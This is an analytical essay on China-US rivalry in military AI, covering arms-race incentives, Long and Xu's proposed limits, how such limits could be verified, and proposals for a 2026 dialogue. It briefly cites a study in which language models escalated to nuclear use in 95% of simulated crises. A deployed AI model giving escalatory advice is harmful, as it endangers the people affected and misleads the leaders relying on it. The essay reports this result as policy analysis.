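Governments decide which military AI to buy long before any crisis, and arms-race stability suffers if one government's purchases push its rival to buy more or to field systems before they are ready. Long's work is more useful on remedies for this problem than on its causes. Zhu and Long's 2019 review only relays Scharre's warning of an arms race, and the passages that Su and Yuan translate from Long and Xu's 2022 article propose limits without explaining the race. Ding and Jiang explain its causes much more fully.

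### Why a state might deploy early

Each side has reasons to fear falling behind. According to one Chinese text in Su and Yuan's survey, Washington believes that a "generational gap" in technology tends to widen, so a country that lags in AI will keep losing ground. Chinese writers worry that China's AI industry depends largely on American technology.

An example with invented scores shows how such fear can lead to early deployment. Suppose two states can each deploy an AI system now or test it for three more years. Each scores 3 if both test and 2 if both deploy. If only one deploys, it scores 2.5 and the other scores 1. Each would rather test if it knew the other would too. But if a state thinks the chance that its rival will deploy is above one in three, deploying gives it the higher average score. If the chance is one in two, deploying averages 2.25 and testing averages 2.

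Secrecy raises that estimate. Ding and Jiang point out that inspectors have learned to count missiles and silos, whereas states can hide military software in ordinary computing centres and change it within months. The same drone can watch a border or attack a base. They cite the arms-control scholar Li Bin's view that states arm in response to the threat they perceive, which may be larger than the real one. Their suggestion that making a system robust may cause it to hide its abilities from inspectors is less convincing, because robustness is the ability to keep working under pressure, which is different from deception.

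AI's dual-use nature adds to the problem. Governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start, but companies lead in AI and want to sell it widely. Ding and Jiang expect this to make agreement harder, because more parties have to accept it. They also expect it to spread the technology as costs fall. Armies can deploy AI sooner, because they can buy finished models from companies.

Qi (2026) argues in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that each state also wants to use the technology to change the balance in its own favour, which contradicts the assumption so far that both would be content to wait. If the payoff from deploying alone is 4 instead of 2.5, a state does better by deploying whether or not its rival does. Openness would then not be enough, and an agreement would need some way to detect and punish cheating.

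Because an unreliable weapon can hurt its owner, Horowitz expects militaries to hold back from deploying unreliable AI. One of the Chinese texts that Su and Yuan translate therefore goes too far in saying that an arms race forces countries to deploy unsafe AI. The temptation to do so is greatest where a fault would not show up until a war.

### Whether "arms race" is the right name

Cai wrote in 2019 that a new cold war driven by AI might already have begun. Huang Zhong wrote in *智能武器* ("Intelligent Weapons", 2020) that a new arms race in such weapons was inevitable.

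Early spending figures do not look much like a race. Zhu Rongsheng (2021), in *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* ("The Challenges of Militarised AI and a China–US Response"), reports that the Pentagon's investment in AI rose from about $600 million in the 2016 financial year to $927 million in 2020, spread over more than 600 projects. It grew by about 11% or 12% a year, and reached little more than 0.1% of the American defence budget. The figures are old, though, and a count of AI projects can miss software bought as part of a ship or missile.

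The best argument against calling the rivalry an arms race is that each military may want AI for reasons unrelated to the other. In an arms race, each side builds because the other does. But the Pentagon uses AI for office work, planning and intelligence on Iran, and would want it for those jobs even if China had no AI. The Chinese military wants help with processing data and running war games. Two armed forces that adopted a useful technology separately would look much like two that were racing. The difference is whether one would slow down if the other stopped, and for much of this software it probably would not.

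Some Chinese scholars also distrust the comparison with the Cold War. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy"), argue that it oversimplifies the world and ignores countries other than China and the United States. In *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism"), Qi (2025) classifies relations between states over AI by how high the risks are and how easy they are to identify. A competitive race is one of four types, alongside regulatory control, coordinated development and cautious isolation. The same two countries could therefore race in one field and cooperate in another.

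The term "arms race" still fits part of the evidence. Qi's 2026 article describes each side treating the other's new deployments as pressure to match or exceed them. Washington has also used export controls to hold China's AI back, which it would not do if it were interested only in making offices more efficient. The term fits submarine-hunting drones and the measures against them, but it describes logistics software poorly. Calling the whole field a race can do harm, because a leader who hears this will think a rival is more likely to be about to deploy.

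### What Long and Xu proposed, and who could check it

In 2022, Long and Xu proposed keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, reserving launch decisions for humans, barring unmanned platforms from delivering nuclear weapons, building agreement through Track II dialogue (unofficial talks between experts from different countries), and tightening export controls.

The ban on unmanned platforms is the easiest to verify because it concerns hardware. Ballistic missiles carry no crew either, so the ban must refer to vehicles such as drones and uncrewed bombers or submarines. Ding and Jiang report that the United States plans both piloted and pilotless versions of its B-21 bomber, which can carry nuclear weapons. Inspectors would have to look inside a pilotless B-21 to see whether it was equipped to carry them. American and Russian inspectors have examined each other's bombers in this way,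 but China has never accepted inspections of its nuclear forces. The ban would also require Russia to give up Poseidon, its nuclear-armed underwater drone.

A ban on AI in nuclear command would be almost impossible to verify. Inspectors would need access to the systems that each state guards most closely, and a state could remove a model before an inspection and reinstall it afterward. The two governments would also have to agree on whether a program that filters noise from a radar signal counts as AI. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, which CISS published in June 2026, Sun Chenghao calls a complete ban unrealistic and adds that both sides should consider the possible benefits of AI in nuclear systems. Sun prefers that they look for narrower red lines that both can accept.

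An outsider could not verify that humans make the launch decision either, but this rule needs less checking because leaders have their own reasons to keep that power. The more likely failure is that a human only approves what the machine recommends, which the rule would allow even if the approval took seconds. Ding and Jiang cite a press report in which operators of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system used in Gaza, said they did little more than approve its choices. They also cite work at Carnegie Mellon University that cut decision time from about twenty minutes to twenty seconds.

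Long and Xu mention the danger of terrorists acquiring AI-enabled small arms. Export controls could help prevent this by subjecting shipments of armed drones to customs inspection, but they would not stop someone from downloading software that turns a commercial drone into a weapon. Beijing would also have to explain how these controls differ from the American technology restrictions it opposes.

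Track II dialogue can help settle what a limit would mean, and it needs no verification because it imposes no limit itself. CISS and the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, have run such a dialogue since October 2019. By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds and produced three reports on terminology. Members of both delegations also wrote *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, which Brookings published.

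In a 2022 working paper that CISS reproduces in a glossary, China classes an autonomous weapon as "unacceptable" only if it meets all five criteria. It must be lethal, act without human involvement throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways humans cannot predict. A drone swarm that chose and killed its own targets would therefore fall outside the definition if it had an off switch. It might not count as "acceptable" either, because China says that acceptable weapons always remain under human control.

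### What the governments have accepted

China's official proposals have been looser than Long and Xu's. On 13 December 2021 the disarmament ambassador Li Song submitted a position paper on military AI to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It called for human control of the weapons and for people to be able to suspend them at any time. According to Ding and Jiang, it also called for managing military AI by grade and type, and for avoiding immature technology that could have serious consequences.

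Su and Yuan note that the paper called for responsible development without defining "responsible". Given how fast China was building AI into its forces, they thought China unlikely to propose rules that would restrict development. In 2023, however, China and the United States were among more than 60 countries that signed a call to action on military AI at The Hague, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. The signatories asked governments, industry and researchers to deal with unintended consequences and the difficulty of assigning responsibility.

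In November 2024, Xi and Biden went further on one point by affirming human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which matches Long and Xu's rule on launches. Their statement did not adopt Long and Xu's proposed bans on AI in nuclear command and on unmanned delivery. Either country could still let software interpret a warning, recommend targets or fly a nuclear-armed drone, provided that a human ordered the attack. The two leaders could agree to this limited commitment partly because neither had to remove a system or admit an inspector.

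AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the general preoccupation with machines launching nuclear weapons distracts from more realistic threats. The commentary begins with a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. That result is a reason to keep such models away from the launch decision, but also to worry about their advice, which the 2024 statement permits.

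Sun suggests building on the statement by asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle, and perhaps extending it to other strategic weapons. Britain and France had already made a similar commitment alongside the United States in 2022, so Russia would be harder to persuade. Sun also wants the United States and China to divide nuclear operations into steps and assess the risk of AI in each. This could cover uses of AI that the statement doesn't address, but the two countries would have to discuss how their nuclear forces work, which neither likes to do.

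### Supporting limits while preparing for their failure

In a 2020 article on lethal autonomous weapons, Long and Xu advised China to help shape international limits on these weapons. They also advised it to prepare for the talks to fail and to speed up its own AI development.

Each part of China's approach is sensible on its own. The UN talks work by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty, and a government that had relied on success would be left exposed. But American planners can see what China is developing more easily than why. In the two-state example, if one state raises its estimate of the chance that the other will deploy from 30% to 40%, deploying becomes its better choice. China's development, meant as insurance against failed talks, could therefore make the talks more likely to fail.

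How much China's AI development feeds the arms race depends on what China builds. More secure communications for its own missile launchers would protect its ability to retaliate without threatening America's. Drones that tracked American missile submarines would threaten America's ability to retaliate. Long and Xu's advice is prudent in principle but too broad as a policy, because "AI development" covers both kinds of system.

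Ding and Jiang gave much the same advice in the same Shanghai journal five years later. They want China to improve its chips, algorithms, early warning and unmanned forces, and to lead in writing global rules. Some of this would be stabilising. They argue that better early warning would give leaders more time and more accurate information. They also suggest asking nuclear states to abandon launch on warning, setting up crisis hotlines, giving advance notice of sensitive military activities, and agreeing not to attack AI in each other's nuclear systems.

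Their explanation of the race is one-sided. They present China's weapons as forced responses to American pressure and hope that global rules will restrain American "hegemony", a framing that will not make Washington more willing to accept such rules. One of their examples is the DF-41, a long-range nuclear missile. The report they cite for it, from November 2017, already describes its test record. The Pentagon had set up Project Maven, the first American AI programme they discuss, only in April of that year. China may have built the DF-41 in response to other American weapons, such as missile defences, but it is very unlikely to have built it in response to American AI.

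Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, emphasises Chinese choices. Kania describes significant Chinese investment in robotics, swarms and other military uses of AI, which builds on the country's existing strength in unmanned systems and missiles. Kania also warns that outsiders find it hard to judge how sophisticated the results are. Chinese official statements support the view that Beijing has its own ambitions. The government's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, a senior official for military science and technology, spoke of the chance to "overtake on a bend", a Chinese phrase for passing a leader when conditions change.

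That does not show that China started the race. In Liu's metaphor someone else is ahead, and most Chinese writers take that to be the United States. US policy also resembles Long and Xu's double advice. Washington has a directive on human judgement in autonomous weapons and has sponsored a declaration on responsible military AI, while pressing ahead with adoption.

By 2025 Zhu Qichao held a similar combination of views. Zhu, by then director of the NUDT think tank, published an essay available in unofficial English translation as *AI Empowerment of National Security*. It calls for AI that does not depend on foreign chips or software and for closer cooperation between military and civilian research. It also proposes that China work through the UN to control the militarisation of AI, and use dialogue with Washington and with the European Union to create "buffer zones" against risk.

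The essay's tone differs from that of the 2019 review, in which Zhu and Long thought it too early to say how autonomous weapons would affect stability. Zhu now argues that AI can greatly widen the gap in power between states and leave backward countries more vulnerable, and finds that global digital governance has almost completely stalled. On that view, a country would be reckless to wait for an agreement. The essay contains no proposal on nuclear command. Zhu wrote it alone, so it is not evidence of whether Long's views changed in the same way.

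### The dialogue agreed in 2026

The talks on AI that Xi and Trump agreed to start in May 2026 followed a short-lived earlier dialogue, in which Chinese and American officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks and governance. After Trump returned to office, he and Xi met in Busan in 2025 and said they would continue to cooperate on AI. CISS described the 2026 agreement as a resumption of talks.

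Chinese scholars quickly proposed an agenda. In the June collection from CISS, Sun advises the governments to deepen the principles they already share on military AI but not to rush into detailed military talks, because nuclear forces are too sensitive and trust is too low. Sun sees more room for work on biological risks, terrorism and the loss of control over advanced AI. Xiao Qian, CISS's deputy director, argues that governments may mistake a system failure for hostile intent, and wants better channels for reporting major AI incidents.

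Qi has the most practical proposal for the military side, a special channel that would deal only with whether a dangerous anomaly was real, local, faked or spreading, and leave blame until later. Each message would follow a short template stating when the incident happened, what it affected, how confident the sender was about who caused it, any signs of deception, and what the sender had done to contain it.

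If a Chinese drone strayed towards an American ship, Beijing could report within minutes when it had lost contact and that it was trying to bring the drone down. The American crew could check the reported time and the drone's later movements against their own radar. They could not rule out a lie, but a false report would have to fit what they could see. Neither side would have to reveal its software or accept inspectors, so a channel for such reports could operate long before Long and Xu's proposed ban on AI in nuclear command became verifiable.
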